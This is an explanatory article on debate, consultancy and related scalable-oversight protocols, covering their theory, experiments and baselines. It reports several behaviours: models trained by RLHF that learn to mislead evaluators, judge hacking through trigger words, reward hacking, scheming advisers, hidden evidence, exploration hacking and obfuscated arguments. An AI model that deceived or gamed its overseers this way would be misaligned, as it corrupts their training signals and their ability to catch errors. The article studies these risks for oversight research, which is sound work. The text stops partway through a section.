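# Debate, Consultancy and Related Oversight Protocols: Choosing and Tuning One for a Task

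## Judging work the judge cannot check, and how each protocol runs

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep supervision accurate when the supervised AI system is more capable than its supervisor. The supervisor may be a person or a weaker model, and may be checking a single answer or grading many answers to train the next system. Most of these methods are based on the idea that if the supervisor cannot check the work alone, strong models will have to help, in an arrangement that is hard to abuse. A protocol is a set of rules for that arrangement, covering who speaks, in what order, what each party sees, and which party, called the judge, decides.

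Two protocols dominate the experiments. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two strong models argue against each other before the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. In consultancy, one strong model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Researchers measure both against direct answering, in which the judge gets no help from a stronger model. They have reported everything from large gains to losses, depending on the task, the judge and the models.

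### When the judge cannot tell

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by whether a person can do them, can only judge the result, or can do neither unaided. A person can label pictures, so a model can learn that task by imitation. Hardly anyone could work out the joint commands that make an oddly built robot do a backflip, but anyone can watch the attempt and judge it. In the third kind of task, the answer has a flaw too subtle for a person to find without help. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. A reader who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is correct or how to improve it.

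A reader who cannot check the work will still form an opinion of it, and a model can learn to win that reader's approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed this under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method in which a model trains to score well with a second model, the reward model, that imitates human ratings. They trained small models on reading comprehension and on programming, where a simple automatic test replaced the imitated ratings. They then paid people to mark the outputs, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. After training, people approved the programs 14.3 percentage points more often, though the programs were barely more correct. On the reading task, with a reward model built from human verdicts on similar arguments, evaluators accepted 65.1 per cent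 of the wrong answers, up from 41.0 per cent. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, but training for reward taught them to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. The models were small and the evaluators hurried, so the exact figures should be treated with caution.

A wrong verdict affects more than one answer when it is used as a reward, because training makes the model produce more of whatever earned the reward. The harm also depends on which mistake the judge makes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that a judge who accepts a bad answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a judge who rejects a good one only withholds a reward.

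Still, it would be wrong to conclude that training needs a near-perfect judge. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty rewards and found that the kind of error mattered more than the rate. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. If the errors fall at random, the useful part of the reward shrinks by the factor

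J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

A judge that accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones has J = 0.6, and the model should learn in the right direction, but more slowly than with a perfect judge. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information, and below zero, training makes the model worse. Models can learn despite much of this noise. One model trained with rewards flipped on 40 per cent of its questions reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, against 75.9 per cent with clean rewards, though a different model collapsed at 30 per cent.

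Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, got a similar result for code. Training compares a group of attempts at each problem, and with probability p they reversed every test result in the group. Up to p = 0.2, the average score late in training stayed within a point of the clean run, although their confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Reversed groups push the model in exactly the wrong direction, but on average a fraction 1 − 2p of the correct push remains, or 0.6 at p = 0.2, which explains the small loss. The losses were larger when they replaced the random flips with a language model that predicted the test results. The best score was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 0.704 with one of 4 billion, against 0.900 with the real tests. Each judge had only one run, and the two differed in more than their error rates.

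A judge's errors are worse when a model can learn to trigger them. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, training with a checker that wrongly accepted responses with the trigger "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under clean training. In another case, a model trained against a language-model judge came to output only the words "Thought Process:" 94 per cent of the time, because the judge tended to approve them. Researchers call it judge hacking when a model in training learns to win approval through the judge's errors rather than by being right.

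Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics using rewards from a weaker Gemini model, which is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). When no opponent criticised its solutions, the model's reward rose while its accuracy fell. The researchers could see this because they had an answer key, which they used to measure accuracy but not to train the model. Developers need a judge for tasks that have no answer key, and on those tasks they would see only the rising reward.

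### Two ways to be the weaker party

Irving asked in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" Experimenters have handicapped the judge in two quite different ways.

Under an information gap, the strong models can see material that the judge cannot. The judge is like someone buying a used car over the phone while a mechanic has it up on a lift. The buyer may be able to reason about rust but hasn't seen the underside. Under a capability gap, everyone sees the same material, but the judge knows less or reasons less well, like a patient looking at the same X-ray as a radiologist. Looking longer won't help the patient interpret it.

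The distinction affects what a helper can do. The mechanic can settle at least part of the question by sending a photograph. The radiologist's patient already has the picture but can't read it, so the radiologist can only offer an explanation, which the patient must assess with the same limited ability.

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges answered questions about a short story they had not read, while the debaters had the full text. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept that design but used language models as debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, included tasks of this type and added "closed" ones, in subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, where there is no hidden article and the judge is simply a weaker model. Carro, Mester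 and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also used no hidden text and had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten little-known scientific and technological developments before lay people or less capable models.

Neither handicap perfectly reproduces the gap that people would face with a far more capable system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that hiding a text leaves the judge's reasoning ability intact, so the experiment does not test what happens when the judge cannot follow the reasoning. Using a weak model as the judge does test that, but the model may be too weak to follow any argument, in which case its verdicts are mostly noise. Real work often has both gaps at once. For example, a manager who receives an analysis of ten thousand contracts has not read them and might not understand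 the relevant law even if she had.

### One question under three protocols

In an invented example, the question is why a town's ferry stopped running in April 1911. The two candidate answers are that the ferryman fell ill and that the harbour council withdrew his licence. Three entries in the council's eighty-page minute book settle the question. On 3 March the council voted to withdraw the licence from 1 April. On 17 March it rescinded the vote. On 4 April the clerk noted that the ferry lay idle because the ferryman had a fever. The strong models have read the minute book, but the judge has not.

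**Direct answering.** The judge gets the question and the two answers and picks one. With only a general idea of ferries and councils, the judge is close to guessing at random. This condition shows how much a judge can do unaided, and Khan and colleagues also used it to check whether their model judges had already seen the stories in training. For questions with a source text, another version lets the judge read the whole source. Khan and colleagues ran this version with their model judges, and Kenton and colleagues adopted it. It gives a rough ceiling for the other protocols, which show the judge only fragments of the text.

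**Consultancy.** The experimenter assigns the consultant one of the two answers, and the consultant argues for it regardless of the evidence. The assigned answer is right half the time, but the judge cannot know when. The consultant and judge take turns, with the judge asking whatever seems useful, and then the judge chooses an answer. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop; the later experiments with model consultants mostly fix the number of rounds, usually at three.

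Suppose the consultant draws the licence as the answer to defend. It accurately quotes the vote of 3 March. The judge asks whether anything happened between the vote and April. The consultant replies that the motion carried comfortably and that the ferry stopped in the month the withdrawal was due to begin. Both statements are true, but neither answers the question, and the judge will probably choose the wrong answer. Had the consultant drawn the fever instead, it would have quoted the note of 4 April and the judge would probably have been right, though the conversation would have looked much the same to the judge.

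Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge hears from one expert it cannot trust and nobody contradicts that expert. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, which real assistants do not do, and researchers dispute whether a consultant with this handicap is a fair baseline.

**Debate.** In the standard form, the experimenter gives two models different answers to defend. Each writes an opening argument without seeing the other's. In later rounds, up to a limit, each can read what the opponent wrote and reply to it. The judge then reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

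In the ferry case, one debater opens with the vote of 3 March and the other with the note of 4 April, so the judge has two genuine quotations that support different answers. In the second round, the debater defending the illness produces the entry of 17 March, which the consultant had an incentive to leave out. Its opponent can still say that the clerk's note describes a single day, but the judge has now seen that the vote was cancelled, and the licence answer looks weak. The judge needed no special skill to get this far, because an opposing debater with access to the same book had an interest in finding the missing entry.

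The hope behind debate is that this will happen in general. Irving and colleagues claimed that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and showed that in an idealised setting a debate between perfect players could settle far harder questions than the judge could check alone. The ferry case came out well because the honest debater found the right page, but in the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, nearly half of the judges' errors came from an honest debater missing an important argument or piece of evidence.

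If the judge has the minute book, the quotations add no new information, and a patient judge can look up all three entries and answer the ferry question without help. To make the task difficult again, one would have to change the question to something like whether a proof or program that everyone can see in full contains a mistake. A debater can then point to the fourth line, which may well help a judge who would never have looked there, but only if the judge can see what is wrong with it.

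### The rules that vary

Experiments under the same name differ in their details, and some of the details bear on the verdict.

The assignment of answers is probably the most important. The consultancy and debate just described use assigned roles, in which the experimenter picks the answer a model must defend. With open roles, the model picks. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would itself have given. In the open debate of Kenton and colleagues, one debater, the protagonist, defends its preferred answer and its opponent has to take the other. Assigned roles make for a balanced test, because a judge who believed every consultant would score 50 per cent. Under open roles, the same judge would be right as often as the consultant. Open roles are closer to practical use, since a developer normally wants to know whether the model's own answer is right. They are also closer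 to the 2018 proposal, where each agent names its own answer and the two may agree. Elasky and colleagues go further with proposer-critic debate, in which one model proposes a solution and a second is free to agree or disagree with it.

Turns can be simultaneous or sequential. With simultaneous turns, both debaters write at once and see only the earlier rounds. With sequential turns, the second debater also sees what the first has just written, and so gets a reply that nobody answers. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two, but Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous turns because their earlier work suggested that judges favour the second speaker. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings and sequential turns afterwards. They also held back each speech until both debaters had finished, because the dishonest debater often took longer and the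 delay would have revealed which one it was.

Debate over hidden material cannot settle a question if the debaters can make the material up. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin that nobody ever uncovers, where two debaters can argue forever about heads or tails. So the experiments with hidden texts include a tool that compares each quotation with the source and marks the ones that match. Khan and colleagues told their judges to trust only marked quotations. But a match shows only that the wording is accurate, so the misleading quotation in the ferry case would have passed.

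Model debaters and consultants can usually also reason in private before they speak. The judge and the opponent see only the finished argument. A model defending the licence answer could therefore write in its private reasoning that the vote of 17 March is a problem and should not come up.

Length limits keep the comparison between protocols fair. Khan and colleagues allowed each debater 150 words a round and a consultant 300, so the judge read at most 900 words of argument over three rounds under either protocol. They also set the limits because model judges tend to be swayed by length.

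Finally there is the judge's part. In the plain form of debate the judge stays silent until the end. In interactive debate the judge may speak after each round, to ask for a clarification or point to a gap. This seems an obvious improvement, yet Kenton and colleagues left it out because Khan's group had found no gain from it. The judges of Michael and colleagues spoke every round, and instead of a bare choice they gave a probability for each answer. Their score was

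log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they put on the correct answer at the end and t the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who went on for three more rounds and finished 80 per cent sure of the right answer scored −0.32 − 0.15 = −0.47. One equally sure of the wrong answer scored −2.47. The rule makes honest probabilities the best policy, and it puts a small price on patience.

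Stopping a debate as soon as the judge feels sure can be a mistake. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska agent then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the Bali agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could have felt certain after any of these moves, and would have been wrong after some of them. In the original proposal, the debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that it thinks would change the judge's mind.

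### Debates that no judge decides

A separate line of research uses "debate" to mean something else. In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, then read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. The final answer is the one they converge on or the one most of them vote for. MIT News' *Multi-AI collaboration helps reasoning and factual accuracy in large language models* describes such a system. The purpose is to get a better answer from the models. There is no weaker party to convince, and no model has to defend a position against attack.

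Results about multi-agent debate therefore tell us little about debate before a judge, and vice versa. If five copies of a model share a misconception, conferring gives them no particular reason to discover it, and their agreement would falsely reassure an outsider who could not check the answer. Performance in multi-agent debate on arithmetic, for example, is not evidence for or against a weak judge's ability to supervise a strong model. Some protocols combine the two. In disagreement resolution, which *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests, two models that disagree look together for the point at issue and may change their answers, but a judge still makes the final decision.

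### Reaching a verdict and training a model

You can run any of these protocols on a question that matters and act on the judge's decision, or you can run it on many practice questions, reward the models according to the verdicts, and then deploy the trained model.

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. They note that once training is over, the agents can state their answers without debating, since a model trained under constant challenge should have learned to give answers that would survive one. Much of the later literature shares this aim, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, but most of the experiments examine verdicts from models that have had no training in the protocol. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical guarantees for debate apply to debaters that have finished training on the judge's verdicts, and that accuracy with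 merely prompted debaters is a proxy for accuracy with trained ones. They add that their models had already been trained to be honest, which may have made them poor at lying when the protocol required it.

So a protocol could do well in one use and badly in the other. A judge who sees through the arguments that today's models produce on request may not see through those of a model that has learned, over thousands of training steps, what this particular judge misses. The two uses also require different amounts of computation. Someone who wants verdicts has to run the whole exchange for every question, while a developer who trains with the protocol runs it only during training, and the trained model then answers questions with no extra computation.

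Even for training, though, a protocol is a doubtful source of reward if its verdicts are no better than the judge's unaided guesses. The first practical question is therefore which protocol gives the most accurate verdict for a given task, judge and strong model.

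## What theory promises for debate, and on what conditions

Supporters of debate have an argument that applies to any task and, if it holds, would make debate the default protocol. It starts from a claim by Irving and colleagues that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. A model facing a capable opponent would then do best by telling the truth, and the judge would only have to recognise a refutation. To show how much this could achieve, Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

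### From a long dispute to a single step

The theoretical model replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computation and play perfectly.

Working alone, the judge can answer only what it can work out in that time. If one model may hand it a piece of evidence, it can answer questions in the class NP, where every correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. A completed sudoku, for example, is hard to find but easy to check. If a second model may reply to the first, the judge can answer questions of the form

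∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

Here the first model has some statement x that makes the judge H answer yes to the question q, whatever reply y the second model gives. Longer debates add more alternations of "some" and "whatever". If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, perfect play lets the judge decide any question in PSPACE. This class contains the questions a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, given unlimited time. Most computer scientists think PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

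Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below 1,000, and the judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime. The answer is 168, but Alice says 170. When she has to split her total at 500, she gives 95 below and 75 above. The second figure is two too high, so Bob points to the upper half. Alice then has to split that half, and at least one of the new counts must be wrong because they add up to a wrong total. After about ten splits the dispute concerns a single number, perhaps 901, which Alice has to call prime. The judge finds that 901 is 17 × 53, and Alice loses. A count up to a billion would need thirty splits. The same halving works on a long calculation if Alice states the result at the midpoint and Bob says which half contains the mistake.

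This is a strong case for debate as the general choice. The judge never has to understand the whole answer, so what we can supervise depends much more on the debaters' skill than on the judge's. The argument isn't specific to any subject, which should appeal to a developer who doesn't know what a future system will be asked to do. One network can play both sides, so neither has to be outmatched. However, Irving and colleagues called the complexity results analogies and did not expect real models to reach all of PSPACE.

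### Could one adviser do as well?

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time judge who questions one untrusted adviser, choosing the questions partly at random, can decide everything in PSPACE, just as a judge of a debate can. Consultancy therefore matches debate if we compare only the size of the class. The earlier comparison gets the judge only as far as NP with a single adviser because that adviser speaks once and, unlike a consultant, answers no questions.

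Shamir's method requires more of the judge, who needs an exact description of the computation to turn into polynomials. The judge then asks the adviser for values at random points, where a false polynomial will almost never match the true one. But nobody can write human judgment as a polynomial. If part of the task is to decide whether a clause is fair to a tenant, the protocol can only take a person's answer, treating that person's judgment as a black box. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the single-adviser theorem fails once a computation includes a black box, but that competition between two models makes efficient checking possible again. Bob can narrow the dispute to one query to the black box, and the judge can then make that query. This is probably the best theoretical reason to prefer two models to one for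 work that rests on human judgment.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) narrow that advantage. They accept that no single-adviser protocol can cover every task with a black box, because the outcome may depend on every one of a thousand judgments and the judge would have to check them all. But in many tasks, the outcome stays the same when a small fraction ε of the judgments is wrong, so the judge can spot-check. In their most efficient protocol for such tasks, the number of human judgments grows with 1/ε, not with the size of the task. They argue that work based on human judgment ought to have this tolerance for error, since people make mistakes. They also object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that a developer may not have them.

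*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses the example of a conference schedule. Suppose the schedule has twenty requirements and breaks one. An organiser who picks requirements at random has to check nineteen of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault. In a debate, an opponent who has spotted the conflict names it, and the organiser checks only that requirement. If the schedule broke five requirements, about eight random checks would be enough, so the opponent would save her much less work. Random checks also work however clever or dishonest the adviser is, but a debate fails if the opponent misses the conflict.

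The same paper allows for the organiser's mistakes, which the other theorems leave out. Its protocol rejects a claim at the first failed check, so a sound schedule is guaranteed to pass only if she carries out every check correctly. If she is 98 per cent reliable on each check and the adviser always answers properly, the guaranteed chance of acceptance after nineteen checks is 0.98¹⁹, or about 68 per cent. An opponent who cuts the nineteen checks to one therefore reduces her risk of error as well as the time she spends.

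### Flaws that nobody can find

So far the honest debater has always been able to find the lie. Bob could say which half of the prime count was wrong because the theory assumes he has unlimited computing power, which real models don't have.

Suppose a number x is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test can show that x is not prime without revealing its factors, but finding the factors is so hard that encryption relies on the difficulty. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run the test and knows that one does, but he can't tell which. Alice divides whichever interval he challenges, and they repeat this until a single number is left. That number is almost certainly not a factor, so Alice wins. Bob would have to factor x to refute her, while Alice can lie without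 doing any hard computation.

Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments. It is a clear counterexample to the claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute, and it has prompted most of the later theory.

One response is doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check, given enough time. Bob names a step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. The honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument. The protocol also uses cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without seeing each other's answers, which makes a false story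 harder to keep consistent.

In one example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study and estimates a 75 per cent probability that a person would find it flawed. If Bob challenges her, human raters look at that study, and she wins if about three-quarters of them find it flawed.

The number of judgments can be very large even if it does not grow. When raters disagree like this, it depends on K, which measures how far the final outcome can shift when the odds of each judgment shift a little. Even at K = 1, the constants in the published protocol come to about twenty million ratings of the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues only wanted to prove that a fixed bound exists, and a tighter proof would presumably lower it.

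The more serious burden is writing the argument. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to document why every part of the code works. Some tasks may not qualify at all, because a very capable system could reach a right answer without being able to explain it in steps a person could follow.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to narrowing but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true, not find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim, Bob gives new figures, and they continue until they reach something a person can judge. Apart from a small reward for agreeing with Bob's first estimate, Alice gains only when she correctly predicts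 how his earlier figure will conflict with his later ones or with the human judgment at the end.

Suppose Alice uses ten intervals in the factoring case. Bob can give each a 10 per cent chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so whichever interval she picks, Bob's estimate is probably off by only ten percentage points. After another such split, it is probably off by only one. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from a false claim when she doesn't know which part of it is false.

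This protection makes the honest prover's task harder, because Bob can also attack a sound argument by doubting many of its parts slightly. She can be sure of winning only if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, for some small number ρ. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, overturning the majority requires discrediting a quarter of those, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion needs every one of q subclaims, ρ rises to q. A developer has to run on the order of ρᵈ debates, where d is the number of levels, before seeing a useful training signal. With five levels, that is about a thousand debates at ρ = 4 and a hundred thousand at ρ = 10. Alice must also split each claim into only a few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's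 computation contains the factor 2³𐞥, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

If an argument is not stable, the protocol tends to reject it, so the developer loses a good answer but does not reward a bad one. The guarantees also describe what training should lead to on average over many questions, so the judge may still get an individual debate wrong. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the theorem's original proof that came from how the paper had defined stability.

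Stability is similar to the slack that Chen and colleagues require, although the definitions differ. Both require the conclusion to survive a few errors in the argument for it. Prover-estimator debate is therefore most useful on much the same kind of task as a spot-checked single adviser. Debate's clearest theoretical advantage is on delicate arguments, where one bad step invalidates the conclusion, but that advantage depends on Alice writing out the whole argument.

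### How little the judge can read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little of a debate the judge could read and still decide correctly. Their measure, debate query complexity, counts the bits that the judge has to look up in the question and the transcript. In the basic protocol, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob gives the address of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the address, the disputed result and the two values that went into it. For a computation of s operations, that takes at most

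log₂(s) + 3

bits, or 43 for a trillion operations. They also prove that for anything debate can efficiently decide, the number need grow only with the logarithm of the question's length n. They put it at around 20 for an input of a million bits. That is log₂ of a million, the least that any question depending on every bit could need, and the theorem allows some multiple of it.

This strengthens the case for debate where human time is scarce. However, most of the 20 bits specify an address, and the final check is a piece of logic that a program could do, so 20 bits does not mean 20 human judgments. How many value judgments a person would have to supply remains an open question. The result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it does not deal with obfuscation on hard enough questions.

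### What training has to deliver

The theorems describe players who have already found their best strategies. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would need to show before relying on the theorems. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. Theirs concerns an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by inventing results. The developer would have to show that training had brought the debaters close to equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing strategy, and that the system is wrong in only a small share of cases there. Continued training would have to keep that share small after deployment. The work would also have to be low-stakes, meaning that a few bad answers could not do unacceptable harm.

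Training may never reach equilibrium. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to catch lies, so whichever one starts lying again wins. A model might also avoid trying some strategies so that training never reinforces them, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. If both debaters held back the same strong counterargument, the judge would never hear it, and the rewards would look normal. One proposed test is to freeze one debater and keep training the other. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, and that a strong safety argument from debate is not possible today.

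Judge error is a separate problem, because asking more people can reduce random errors but not errors they all share. The theorems provide no way to detect shared errors, since they define the right answer by human judgment. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still uses this definition. If people reliably believe the more confident speaker, perfect play includes sounding confident, and training would push both debaters towards judge hacking. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines this risk by planting rhetorical strategies in debates with known answers. It kept only the debates in which the planted strategy had swayed a model judge, so its results don't show how often such strategies would work in ordinary debates.

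Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train prover-estimator debate with real language models, and every assumption they checked failed to hold. Copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters played Alice and Bob on questions about long passages, and a stronger model ruled on the final claims. Bob's probabilities did not improve reliably, and his accuracy stayed around 0.6. Alice's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, and her average reward was mostly negative. The stronger model's rulings were noisy. Models with three and eight billion parameters did not learn steadily either.

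They call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, which is more than their evidence supports. In the main run, Alice got only about twenty updates and hardly moved from her starting point. Training seems never to have got going, so the run isn't evidence about whether honesty would win once training worked. They did not test obfuscation, and they say the result does not refute the theory. It does expose a practical gap, since rewarding good decompositions can't help until the model produces some.

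### What follows for one task and one judge

The theorems don't predict how accurate a particular judge will be. They describe what a protocol can achieve with ideal players on whole classes of questions, while someone judging contracts needs to know how accurate they will be on those contracts with the two models debating them. Irving and colleagues expected that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' skill would matter, but they regarded whether people are above that threshold as an empirical question.

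Most experimental debates also differ from the debates in the theorems. Three rounds of halving reduce a thousand-step argument to 125 steps, which may still be far too many to check. When speeches are free-form, the debaters don't have to narrow the dispute. Whether debate beats consultancy or loses to it under those conditions, the result neither confirms nor refutes the theorems.

Theory offers a way to guess in advance where debate should help. In a dispute over whether a contract contains a forbidden clause, one debater can point to the clause, and a judge who can read it can settle the matter. A dispute over whether a ten-year investment plan is wise may depend on forty small estimates, none of them clearly wrong, and the opponent may have nothing to point to. Theory therefore gives a good reason to try debate first for the contract but a much weaker one for the plan, where a developer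 would have to measure debate against the alternatives.

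## Setting up a fair comparison: baselines and scores

Comparing debate with the alternatives requires choosing a baseline and a score, and either choice can reverse the ranking. For example, a consultancy judge who agrees with every adviser does no supervising. That judge scores 50 per cent in assigned consultancy, but 90 per cent in open consultancy if the adviser picks the right answer 90 per cent of the time. If debate reached 80 per cent on the same questions, it would beat assigned consultancy by 30 percentage points and lose to open consultancy by 10.

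Real advisers are often reliable enough that a judge can score well by deferring to them. The strong model used by Kenton and colleagues picked the right answer on 88 per cent of questions about an article hidden from the judge, 84 per cent of closed questions and 71 per cent of questions with images. A judge could have matched those figures by always accepting the model's answer. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all three kinds of task, but was no more accurate overall than open consultancy.

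### Who picks the adviser's side

In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) argued that researchers should stop using the assigned baseline. He proposed training an adviser that picks a side and justifies it. The judge estimates the probability that this side is right, and the adviser receives that probability as its reward. After training, the developer takes the adviser's choice as the final answer.

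If the best case for the correct answer is more convincing than the best case for the incorrect one, an adviser trained to be convincing will argue for the correct answer, even if it is scheming (pretending to cooperate while working against its overseers). Assigned consultancy needs the same condition to do better than chance. In Roger's view, it therefore offers almost no extra protection, and it discards the adviser's knowledge of which answer is right. It also discourages the adviser from working through a long calculation in front of the judge, because half the time the result would contradict the answer it has to defend.

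Roger thinks open consultancy can sometimes beat debate as well. Suppose true answers are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any single argument is very noisy and the adviser cannot predict the noise. The outcome of a debate is then close to random, while an open consultant always chooses the true answer because that gives it the best chance of convincing the judge. Roger admits that the assumptions are somewhat unrealistic. One of them is that an argument is just as convincing with its rebuttal beside it, which removes most of the reason for holding a debate. He gave a probability of 0.7 that a trained open consultant would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on QuALITY, the collection of questions about short stories that Michael and colleagues used.

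A researcher who had worked on the consultancy experiments replied that the even split was meant to measure how much information the judge gains from a protocol, not to get answers in practice. If the judge already knows that an adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, always deferring gives 90 per cent accuracy with no supervision. In a debate that starts from even odds, the judge has no such adviser to defer to. Open consultancy should therefore be compared with a debate in which the model also chooses its own answer. Roger agreed that debate used as a training reward would share the benefits he had claimed.

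Akbir Khan, first author of the 2024 experiments with model debaters, objected that convincingness depends on the protocol. A capable model can write plausible proofs both that √3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a lay judge who sees only one may accept it, whichever it is. In a debate, the judge sees both and has to choose. On questions where the lie is more convincing, a scheming open consultant will lie every time, while one whose answer is assigned has to argue for the truth half the time. (Khan's comment prints the inequality the other way round, apparently by mistake.) Roger answered that a developer should be able to identify the questions on which the judge has no useful signal. That seems optimistic, because a judge fooled by a convincing false proof usually doesn't know it.

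Julian Michael returned to the point in 2026, replying to *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, published that year, which compares proposer-critic debate with open consultancy. He granted that open consultancy is more realistic in some ways, but said that scalable oversight has to test the adversarial setting and that otherwise researchers are "just playing around with scaffolding methods". Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal agreed that their format was not adversarial and said they wanted to test both kinds of format under training.

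Michael is right about safety claims. Today's models mostly pick the correct answer and argue for it, which is the behaviour oversight is supposed to secure, and an experiment that assumes this behaviour cannot show what would happen without it. Roger's baseline is the relevant one for a developer who has such a model and wants accurate answers now, because a debate that is less accurate than deferring to the model doesn't help them.

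Kenton and colleagues' open results do not settle Roger's prediction. The researchers trained no adviser, and the judge still made the decision. For the open results, they reused the assigned consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have given by itself.

### Hearing both sides without a debate

In assigned consultancy, unlike in debate, the judge hears a case for only one answer, and nobody attacks that case. To separate the effects of these two differences, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, added two baselines alongside ordinary single consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge rates two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and the experimenter averages the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant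 has seen the other's.

Suppose the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 after hearing the case for it, and gives the wrong answer 0.7 after hearing the case for that one. Under single consultancy the judge believes both advisers and scores 50 per cent. Under ensembled consultancy the average probability of the right answer is

(0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6,

so the judge gets the question right from the same two speeches. The correction matters most with agreeable judges. GPT-4 Turbo sided with the consultant 72 per cent of the time until Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on human judgments.

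On questions about short stories hidden from the judge, double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate. Much of debate's lead on this task seems to have come from the judge hearing both sides, and comparatively little from rebuttal. The debaters were versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and stronger models might refute each other better.

Elasky and colleagues use the name "double consultancy" for a different test, in which two consultants each write and defend their own solution to a programming problem. The solutions may be similar, so the judge may not hear a case against either. They ran the test to check whether debate had won simply by using more computation. In preliminary runs, adding the second consultant raised the judge's macro-F1 (defined below) from 0.695 to 0.717 with one pair of models, a change within the noise, and lowered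 it from 0.694 to 0.638 with a weaker pair. The extra computation therefore did not help when it was used only for more advocacy.

### What the judge could do alone

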